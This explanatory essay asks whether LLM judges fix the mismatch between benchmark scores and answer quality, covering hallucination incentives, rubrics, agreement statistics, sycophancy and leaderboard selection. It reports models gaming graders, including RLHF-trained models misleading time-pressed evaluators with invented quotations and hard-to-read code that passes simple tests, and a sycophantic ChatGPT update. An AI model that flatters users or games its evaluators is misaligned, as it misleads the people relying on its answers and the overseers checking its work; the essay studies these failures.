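# Can LLM judges remove the evaluation asymmetry of benchmarks and human graders?

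## What is an evaluation asymmetry, and what is an LLM judge?

Developers compare large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by giving each model the same questions, scoring the answers and reporting the total. The questions and the scoring rule together make up a benchmark. The scores used to come from either an answer key or human graders. Since about 2023, another language model, called an LLM judge or autograder, has often done the grading. The case for using an LLM judge depends on what the older methods get wrong.

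Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open-source model for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to give a date only if it knew. Over three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. The model ignored its instructions, but on an ordinary benchmark guessing would have been the better strategy. OpenAI's companion article, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), explains that a guess of "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always earns zero. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits it doesn't know, though most users would rather hear "I don't know" than a made-up date.

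### Three ways to score well without doing well

We can call this kind of gap an evaluation asymmetry. The term has no settled definition, so our working definition is a systematic mismatch between what raises a score and what makes an answer good, which a model can exploit. If a tired grader marks some essays a point too high and others a point too low, the errors are noise and mostly cancel over a few hundred essays. But a grader who always gives an extra point for length introduces a bias that doesn't cancel, and anyone who notices can exploit it by writing longer essays. In *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ask whether autograders' disagreements with people are random noise or a consistent pattern.

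The birthday case is one form of the asymmetry: a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention, a response that declines to answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reviewed popular benchmarks and found that the vast majority grade answers as right or wrong, typically counting an abstention as wrong. Under that rule, guessing never lowers a model's score. Because the rule causes this asymmetry, changing the rule could in principle remove it, whoever or whatever does the grading.

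Another form of the asymmetry comes from the grader's limited time and skill. A grader can see at a glance that an answer is fluent, confident and well organised, but may need an hour to check one figure in it. Language models have a similar weakness. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early and much-copied study of LLM judges, gave GPT-4 a school arithmetic problem about a customer who buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. When asked to solve the problem itself, GPT-4 got the right total, $280. When asked to judge two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it declared $295 correct, and its written working added 100, 90 and 90 to get 295.

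The same team took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each one with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%. Those models are old, and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no correlation between length and verdict in 21 newer judges, though it used only one pairwise prompt. Padding is also only one of many signals that are easy to produce.

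A model or its developer can also try many times against a grader that stays fixed. If the grader wrongly passes one bad answer in twenty, the chance that it passes at least one of fifty independent bad answers is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A process that keeps whatever passes will then keep a bad answer. This can happen without anyone intending it, because scores influence the choice of data, architectures and algorithms throughout a model's development, as Kalai and colleagues note in their 2026 paper. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a mild case. If a test only checks whether a chatbot searches the web when it should, developers who tune against the test may end up with a chatbot that searches for almost everything. Anthropic's team had to add questions that the model should answer from memory.

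### How a judge reaches a verdict

LLM judges caught on because human graders and automatic checks both have drawbacks. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Automatic checks are fast, but they compare an answer with a fixed target, and a good answer may not match it. On the CORE-Bench benchmark, a rigid check rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults, and ran the model with less restrictive software, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%. A language model can recognize that two numbers are the same to any reasonable precision, or that two differently worded explanations make the same point.

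You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the procedure as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the item being judged, usually an answer, C is its context, and ŷ is the verdict. In practice, a program fills in a template with grading instructions, the original question and the answer. It may add a reference answer, which is a correct or expert answer given to the judge but not to the graded model, or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with different weights. The judge then generates text, usually some reasoning followed by a score. The program extracts the score and averages it with the scores from other questions.

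An invented example, with an invented library, shows the parts:

> Grade the answer using the rubric. Give your reasons first, then a score out of 5. If you lack the information to decide, reply "Unknown".
>
> Question: When did the Harlow Street library open?
>
> Reference answer: 12 May 1931.
>
> Answer to grade: The library opened in 1934, after a long campaign by local teachers.
>
> Rubric: The date matches the reference answer (3 points). The reference answer supports every claim in the answer (2 points).

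A judge might return this verdict:

> The answer gives the date as 1934, but the reference answer gives 1931, so the date gets 0 of 3. Nothing in the reference answer supports the campaign by teachers, so that gets 0 of 2. The score is 0.

A plain "I don't know" would have earned 2 points, since it states nothing unsupported. Under this rubric, then, a wrong guess does cost more than an abstention, but the credit for that goes to whoever wrote the rubric. And if the reference answer were missing, the judge would have only its own memory to check the date against. The detail about the teachers might even make the answer look better informed. (The option to reply "Unknown" follows a recommendation from Anthropic, which found that judges otherwise tend to make things up.)

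Reference answers can help an LLM judge a great deal when a question has one right answer. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders. With the default prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to reason through the problem first reduced the failures to 6, and giving it a reference solution reduced them to 3. Open-ended tasks often have no such solution. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) left one dataset out of its reference-based tests because the dataset lacked suitable reference answers.

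Rubrics are the usual substitute. Dubois and colleagues describe a researcher who grades answers to open questions from 1 to 10. One question is which parts of their aircraft wartime statisticians chose to reinforce. "The areas with the least bullet holes" gets about 3 points. An answer that also explains that planes hit in those places often did not come back gets 9 or 10. The researcher then gives the rubric and a few graded examples to a judge. A judge can apply a rubric as a whole or check one criterion at a time, and Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each dimension of quality.

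The library example uses pointwise judging, in which the judge scores one answer alone. In pairwise judging, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues describe the trade-off between them. Pointwise scores can miss small differences between two good answers, and they are likely to drift if the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison is better at detecting small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so 10 models make 45 pairs and 100 models make 4,950. Pairwise judges can also show position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The standard precaution is to run every pair in both orders. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when the same answer won both times.

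In all these set-ups, the judge can use only what it learned in training and what the prompt contains. If an AI agent reports that it has fixed a file, a judge reading the report cannot open the file to check. A survey by You and colleagues covers newer judges that can run code, search for documents or inspect files before they decide.

### Where the verdicts go

Leaderboards, the most visible use, rank models by average score or by how often they win pairwise comparisons. Buyers and developers choose models partly based on these rankings.

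In training, the judge's verdict is used as a reward, a number that training is meant to increase. The model being trained (called the policy) produces answers, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) attributes the growing interest in rubric-based judging to this use in fields where a program cannot easily verify an answer.

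Companies also use judges to monitor products. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a system at Meta for agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. Each judge answers one narrow question, such as whether the agent made up a fact, with a yes or no and written reasons. Separate rules combine the answers into an outcome for the whole conversation. Meta runs the same judges before release and on live traffic, so a gap between the two results suggests a difference in the conversations rather than in the grader. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of people who build AI agents, 52% used LLM judges and 74% relied on human checks, and many used both. Every team interviewed in depth that used a judge also had people review some of its verdicts.

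The same flaw in a judge does more damage in some of these settings than in others. On a leaderboard, a developer may pick the best of a few dozen versions. A policy in training may make millions of attempts, which gives it far more chances to find whatever the judge wrongly rewards. A monitored product may not be optimized for the judge's score at all until someone starts using that score to choose the next version.

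### How to tell whether a judge is any good

The usual way to check a judge is to have people label some answers and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. Exact match is the share of verdicts that equal the human label. (For pairwise judging, Norman and colleagues follow the common practice of leaving out items that humans called a tie.) Exact match is easy to understand, but it is also easy to inflate. If people pass most answers, a judge that passes nearly everything will match them most of the time, regardless of what the answers say.

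Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It asks how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the judge achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a human each pass about 82% of answers. Two raters who passed answers at random at that rate would agree about 70% of the time, because 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 is roughly 0.70. If the judge and the human actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.5, which means their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, cites a study with a similar gap between the two measures, reporting 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data.

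Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one label dominates. If two raters each flag 2 answers in 100 as unsafe, but flag different ones, they agree on 96 of the 100, yet kappa is slightly below zero. That score is fair if the rare cases are the ones that matter, as they often are in safety testing. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the chance-corrected figures for this reason. Neither number separates false acceptance, where a judge passes a bad answer, from false rejection, where it fails a good one.

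A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict each time it sees the same answer, and valid if that verdict is right. Norman and colleagues give the extreme example of a judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first. Its verdicts on the same prompts would be the same every time, but they would carry no information about quality. Reliability can even fall as validity improves. Luo and Gao observe that at Meta, human raters can become less consistent with one another while their labels get better, as they stop marking nearly everything negative and begin to catch more of the real positives.

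A judge needs a good human standard, and saying that it agrees with humans means little without specifying which humans and what they were doing. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, took 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had each rated. One judge's scores correlated at about 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers', where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the rest of the panel's, so they were not rating at random. They seem to have measured something else, because their ratings varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system that had summarised it. The result comes from one dataset and one family of judge models, the two panels followed different procedures, and Narayanan does not claim to know which panel was right.

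Even agreement with experts can mislead. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 models with human annotators on 20 datasets and warn that people and models may appear aligned simply because similar biases affect both. If a human grader and an LLM judge both mistake a confident tone for knowledge, they will agree on the wrong verdict, and that agreement will raise the judge's scores on both exact match and kappa.

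## What do benchmarks and human graders reward besides good work?

Answer keys don't reward a confident tone, length, or flattery, but they do reward the wrong behavior on questions that a model cannot answer.

### Why guessing pays under an answer key

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting a question right. If the benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper that abstaining is never the best choice when the grader awards only 0 or 1 and always gives abstentions 0. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, at least one has some chance of earning the point, while abstaining has none.

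Taking off points for errors changes this. With a penalty of 1 per error, the same guess is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4, and the model does better to abstain and keep its 0. For any chance p of being right and any penalty L, a guess is worth

p − (1 − p)L

which is above zero only when p is greater than

t = L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so it is worth making any guess that could be right. An examiner can get the same effect without negative marks by awarding t points for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, it makes sense to answer only when more than 75% sure.

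Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers. Of the ten benchmarks in Kalai and colleagues' review, only WildBench gives any credit for "I don't know", and not much. It uses language models to grade replies to real user chats on a 10-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An LLM judge that followed these instructions perfectly could still score a made-up answer above an honest "I don't know".

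This affects which model looks better. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and two OpenAI models answered them as follows:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but if each error subtracted a point, o4-mini would score about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. Kalai and colleagues then ran both models again, telling them that only correct answers would count and to guess if unsure. This time GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and was more accurate than o4-mini, 21.8% to 20.2%. Its accuracy was lower in the first run because it abstained, even though it could answer at least as many questions correctly as o4-mini.

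A prompt like that gives the question an open rubric, which states how errors and abstentions will be scored. To see how open rubrics affect a developer's incentives, the same team tested a simple defence against hallucination on four frontier models. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the first answer stands, and if not, the model abstains. The table gives average scores without and with this check.

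| Model | Plain accuracy | Penalty of 1, model not told | Penalty of 1, model told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced errors for all four models, but it also discarded some correct answers, so plain accuracy fell for each model. A developer who wants high leaderboard accuracy would leave it out. When scoring deducts a point for each error, the check raises the overall score.

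The middle column slightly complicates the case for open rubrics, because a penalty makes the check worthwhile even when the model isn't told about it. Telling the model does raise scores before the check, from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4 and from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5, because the models hold back some answers. They still don't hold back enough. When the stated penalty rose to 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than refusing to answer anything.

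With an open rubric and no penalty, the score also went up slightly, from 0.71 to 0.73 for Gemini 3 Pro, but the procedure was different. Abstaining is pointless when errors aren't penalized, so the researchers instead asked the model to pick the better of its two answers.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the idea's main weakness, which is that people seldom tell a chatbot how much harm a wrong answer would do. A model could adjust very well to announced penalties and still guess in ordinary conversation, and an open-rubric benchmark wouldn't detect this. The three categories of right, wrong and no answer also don't cover a reply like "I'd guess 1931, but check", which is often the most useful thing to say.

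A better scoring rule can't supply missing knowledge either. The same paper argues that some errors are unavoidable in a model that has only learned to predict text, because one-off facts follow no pattern. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can turn many of those errors into abstentions, but only if abstaining scores better than guessing.

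### What human raters overlook

Human graders can give credit for a hedged answer, or for an unexpected one that isn't in any answer key. They also respond to things that don't affect the score when answers are graded against a key.

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate model outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked. A second group marked specific errors in the same 900 outputs, such as repetition, irrelevance or false statements. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. This incentive looks a lot like the one on a right-or-wrong benchmark, where guessing scores better on average than not answering, although refusing a request isn't quite the same as admitting ignorance.

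A second experiment suggests that the raters often failed to notice false statements, rather than noticing them and not minding much. The researchers gave models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or assertively, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, using Wikipedia or Google to check. The researchers also checked a sample themselves, and found factual errors in 12.5% of the cautious outputs, 20.3% of the ordinary ones and 24.6% of the assertive ones. The crowdworkers' figures ran in the opposite order, at 7.1%, 4.3% and 2.2%.

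The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they had fewer claims to get wrong, and this may explain part of the difference in true error rates. The researchers labeled only 300 examples themselves for each type of error, and they concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Neither point explains why raters missed about nine in ten of the errors in assertive text.

This seems to happen partly because raters form an overall impression that influences their other judgments. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that belonged to a different prompt. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Asking raters to score separate criteria may therefore not fix human grading, because the scores may still depend on their overall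 impression.

Ratings also rose as responses got longer, until the responses became repetitive. Assertive responses tended to be rated higher too, with a correlation of 0.68, though it is hard to say whether assertiveness raised the ratings or good answers simply sounded more assertive.

### How much do people reward agreement?

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear. Many researchers suspect that it comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a chatbot on people's preferences. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a preference model or reward model, learns to predict which answer they will choose. The chatbot is then trained to give answers that the preference model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the preference model will score those answers higher,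 and the chatbot will learn to give them.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had published. They used GPT-4 to label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful or more polite, and then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, but the effect was modest. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favored more truthful answers.

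"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used 266 common misconceptions to compare answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user. The preference model behind Claude 2 chose a persuasive, sycophantic answer over a bare correction 95% of the time. Adding an explanation to the correction helped a lot, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time.

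Those percentages are for the preference model, which was trained on both human and AI judgments. Crowdworkers who saw the explained corrections mostly preferred them, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't check facts online, but they also had no stake in the question because the misconception was an imaginary user's. People judging responses to their own misconceptions may well do worse.

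Sharma and colleagues' work, now three years old, leaves open whether agreement was a fault in those comparisons, since a model should agree with a user who is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separate justified agreement from unjustified agreement. They took three collections of human preferences, had a language model label each user claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and scored how far each answer went along with the claim. Their measure is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

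Overall, the gap in favor of agreement was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues used. It was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a prompt to two unnamed models and choose the better reply. In Community Alignment, a newer dataset with raters from five countries, it was only 1.5 points. Much of the preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it. For valid factual claims, the gap was a little over 14 points in each of the first two datasets. This weakens the claim that people reward flattery indiscriminately.

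But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a bad justification for how they had treated someone, Chatbot Arena voters still preferred answers that didn't push back, by 23.4 points. The gap was 3.4 points in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the answer that pushed back. Who the raters are and what instructions they receive seem to matter a great deal. Chatbot Arena voters choose whatever they personally like. Community Alignment raters were taking part in a study of differing values, which may have made them more critical.

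The Meta team used an LLM judge to measure human bias. The judge matched the majority label from three of the paper's authors on 92% of 299 test items, and two other judges produced results in the same overall direction, so the broad pattern is probably sound. The figures for small subsets of the data deserve more caution.

### What happens when a model trains on human approval

Because training applies the same preference over and over, a preference of a few percentage points can matter more there than it might in an occasional rating. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects the people who check the answers.

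In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage but had only three minutes, too little time to read it properly. In the programming task, a model wrote code to solve a problem, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They earned more for correct verdicts and judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

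For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and another with one built from people's verdicts on this kind of argument. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study usually checked code with a couple of simple tests.

After training, evaluators approved more of the answers: 9.4 percentage points more with the general reward, 6.0 more with the task-specific one and 14.3 more in programming. The share of answers that were really correct barely moved. The rate of false acceptance, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, rose sharply:

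| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Errors had become harder to spot, even though the evaluators tried as hard as before. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, a wrong argument might switch from defending one option to defending the other, but afterward the arguments were consistent and backed by invented quotations and statistics that evaluators found convincing. Wrong programs had become tangled and hard to read, so evaluators stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on tests, which the programs passed. In one example, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full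 set.

Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. The researchers also trained a version that was rewarded for correct answers instead of the stand-in for human approval. Its accuracy went up, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This control is the best reason to blame the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The models were small and are now old, and both tasks put people under time pressure. The researchers didn't test whether more skilled evaluators would have resisted the effect. But time pressure is normal in practice. People who vote on a public website often spend a minute or less, and a developer who spot-checks a few answers to see whether training has worked is in a similar position to the evaluators.

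OpenAI had a version of this problem in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon noticed that the model praised almost anything they told it, including plainly bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In early May, it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

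The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in a small user trial. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update anyway. Because several things changed at once, the thumbs data may not have been the main cause of the sycophancy. The trial is more worrying because it asked users whether they liked the model, and they seemed to like a sycophantic one.

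### Picking the best of many versions

Developers can also exploit a grader's quirks without any training, by making many versions of a model, collecting votes on each and publishing only the winner. In 2025 this practice became the subject of a public dispute over Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. The site scores each model from visitors' votes using the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates a model's strength from its head-to-head results. A model with a 50-point lead over another beats it about 57% of the time.

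*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these contests. It found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Developers did not have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

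Selection of this kind inflates scores even when all the variants are equally good. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so some come out too high and some too low, and a developer who publishes the highest will usually publish one that is too high. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models from other developers in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

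The operators' reply, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, argues that the difference between the identical copies is statistical noise because their margins of error overlap. This is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, since a developer who chooses the highest score benefits from that noise.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect, and LMArena's argument is stronger here. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, reporting about 50 points from 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points from 10 variants in another. LMArena replied that these figures depend on how much the simulated scores vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

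A rough calculation helps reconcile these results. The highest score among 50 equally good variants should be about 2.25 standard errors above their true score, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5. The two identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way, which suggests a standard error nearer 10, and picking the highest of 50 would then gain more than 20 points. So luck alone can move a model up several places while votes are few, but it probably can't produce a jump of 100 points.

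The larger gains in the simulation would need variants that truly differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note on the dispute, argues that gains from such variants shouldn't count as bias, because helping to select the best model is part of a benchmark's job. The argument works if "best" has its ordinary meaning, but on this leaderboard it means the model that gets the most votes, and a developer can aim for votes directly, as Meta did with its Llama 4 entry. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. The site then added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

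Access to Chatbot Arena's data may also help a model score well. Singh and colleagues found that increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The change brought little benefit on other tasks, which suggests that the model had adapted to the test more than it had improved. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts graded by an LLM judge, so the result doesn't directly measure the effect on human votes. It does suggest that models can still adapt to the test when an LLM judge replaces human voters.

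Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score, including those of abandoned variants, and to set a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time. After the dispute, LMArena adopted a milder policy. If a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score was provisional until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. Under the current rules, which Arena (2026) updated in April, the score of any model first tested anonymously is preliminary until the model has collected enough fresh votes. Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately.

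Fresh votes are good at correcting for luck, because a variant that scored well by chance will fall back to its true level. But the new votes come from the same kind of visitor, so they do little to correct for taste. A variant that won because its answers agreed with people or sounded confident should keep winning.

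## What are the arguments that judges remove the asymmetry, and that they only move it?

An LLM judge could replace such voters. Some researchers believe a judge with good instructions can reward good work directly, while others expect it to have new quirks that models can exploit.

### The case that judges remove it

Different people hold different parts of this case, often for practical reasons such as cost. Put together, the argument is:

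1. A judge can respond to the meaning of an answer, so a task no longer needs a short answer that a program can match.
2. People can tell a judge to give credit for honest uncertainty.
3. A judge applies one standard to every answer and never tires.
4. People can measure a judge's errors and revise its prompt.
5. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it.

Therefore, people can design a judge whose scores rise only when answers get better, which leaves models no mismatch to exploit.

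Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *AsymmetryZero*, develop the point about meaning. Most of them work at PortexAI, a company with its own private benchmark. They argue that exact matching fails on open-ended tasks, but that asking a judge for an overall verdict leaves the grading policy buried in the prompt. They want an expert to write out each criterion, give it a weight, and say whether a program or a panel of judges should check it. The score is then

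S = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where the weights w add up to 100, and each v is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. On judged criteria, a strict majority of the panel decides. The software records every vote, so a developer who doubts a score can trace it to a particular criterion and rewrite it.

A rubric like this could also credit honest uncertainty. The library rubric gave "I don't know" 2 points out of 5, so a guess would raise the expected score only if it had more than a 40% chance of being right. A judge could also credit an answer like "I'd guess 1931, but check". But someone has to write such a rule, and WildBench's instructions show how easily it can go wrong.

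The consistency argument goes back at least to *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023). Researchers can rarely recruit the same human graders twice, but they can give a model the same instructions, samples and questions again. *UMBRELA* (2024), which introduces an open-source judge for search results, adds that a model may outperform human assessors who know little about a subject and misread what the searcher wanted.

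A single LLM judge is consistent, but this also means its quirks affect every answer, whereas the quirks of a hundred human graders partly cancel out.

The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. People can correct the errors they have found in a judge, but a model can still exploit a single error they have missed.

### Is checking easier than producing?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei uses "asymmetry of verification" for the idea that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. This differs from the asymmetry between scores and quality, but it could help close that gap. If checking is easier, a judge may catch mistakes in work it couldn't have done itself.

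Solving a hard sudoku, for example, may take an hour of trial and error, but checking the completed grid takes a few minutes. No wrong grid can pass if you confirm that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are unchanged.

A long report might contain 200 citations, one of them false. The author may have invented it in seconds, but a checker who doesn't know which one it is would need nearly 17 hours to check all 200 sources at five minutes each. Checking a random 20 gives only a 10% chance of catching it. A judge that sees only the report can't open any of the sources, and the false citation may look just like the others. Wei accepts that such cases exist, and notes that checking every statement in an essay might take longer than writing it.

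The sudoku rules cover everything that could be wrong with a grid, and all the evidence is on the page. With the report, the checker has to establish that nothing is false, using evidence from outside it. Checking a specific accusation is much easier, because anyone can confirm the bad citation in five minutes once someone points to it. A checker can also make the author do some of the work, for example by rejecting any report that doesn't quote the passage supporting each claim.

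Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition math problem trivial to check, and that a good set of tests does much the same for a program. But someone has to prepare the key or the tests, and any gaps in them carry over to the grading.

Some supporters of judges argue instead that a model good at a task should be able to recognize good work on it. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, quote a version of this argument about translation and reply that weakness at a task may likewise make a model a worse judge of it, even if comparing answers is easier than writing them. They give little evidence for this, but it seems plausible for mathematics and factual questions. GPT-4's mistake with the bookshop sum weakens the supporters' argument, because it shows that being able to do a task doesn't guarantee being able to check it.

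### The case that judges only move it

The opposing argument is:

1. A judge's score is still a proxy for quality.
2. A judge's habits come from human text and human ratings.
3. A judge may share the blind spots of the models it grades.
4. Verdicts are cheap, so a judge is easy to optimize against.
5. Validating a judge takes the same human labels that it was supposed to replace.

Therefore, a new grader brings a new mismatch between score and quality, and models that train or compete on its scores will find it.

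Chehbouni and colleagues make the broadest published case for this side. They examine four common assumptions about judges: that they can stand in for people, evaluate capably, scale, and save money. They conclude that the evidence doesn't yet justify the enthusiasm for judges. They don't want to abolish judges, because they think judges could, for instance, spare people from grading traumatic material. *LLJ Cards* (2026) is similarly practical and offers a set of questions to help people use judges more validly.

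The premise about human habits follows from RLHF, whose success encouraged researchers to use models in place of human graders. A model trained on the ratings of people who like an assertive tone may learn to reward that tone too. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a similar weakness in safety judges, some of which can misclassify harmful text as harmless because it includes an apology.

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) puts the worry about blind spots more strongly, calling it circular for one language model to grade another. If the two share biases or training data, a high score may only mean that the answer "sounds like what an LLM would write". The paper proposes that human experts decide what information an answer should contain, and that the LLM judge only look for that information.

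*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) states, "What a judge cannot distinguish is what the policy may exploit." If a judge can't tell a real citation from an invented one, training has no reason to favor the real one, and invented ones are easier to produce. The low cost of model judges makes this worse because a developer can collect a million verdicts from a model far more easily than from people.

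The argument about validation is harder to assess. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that human ratings should be the standard for judges. Their example is SummEval, the collection of news summaries that Narayanan also used. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored their fluency from 1 to 5. Researchers who later tested judges on the same data had the judges rate summaries singly or in pairs, sometimes on scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. One team left fluency undefined and another wrote its own definition. These differences make correlations between the judges' scores and the human ratings hard to interpret. The correlations also depend on who the human raters are, as Narayanan found with the expert and crowdworker panels.

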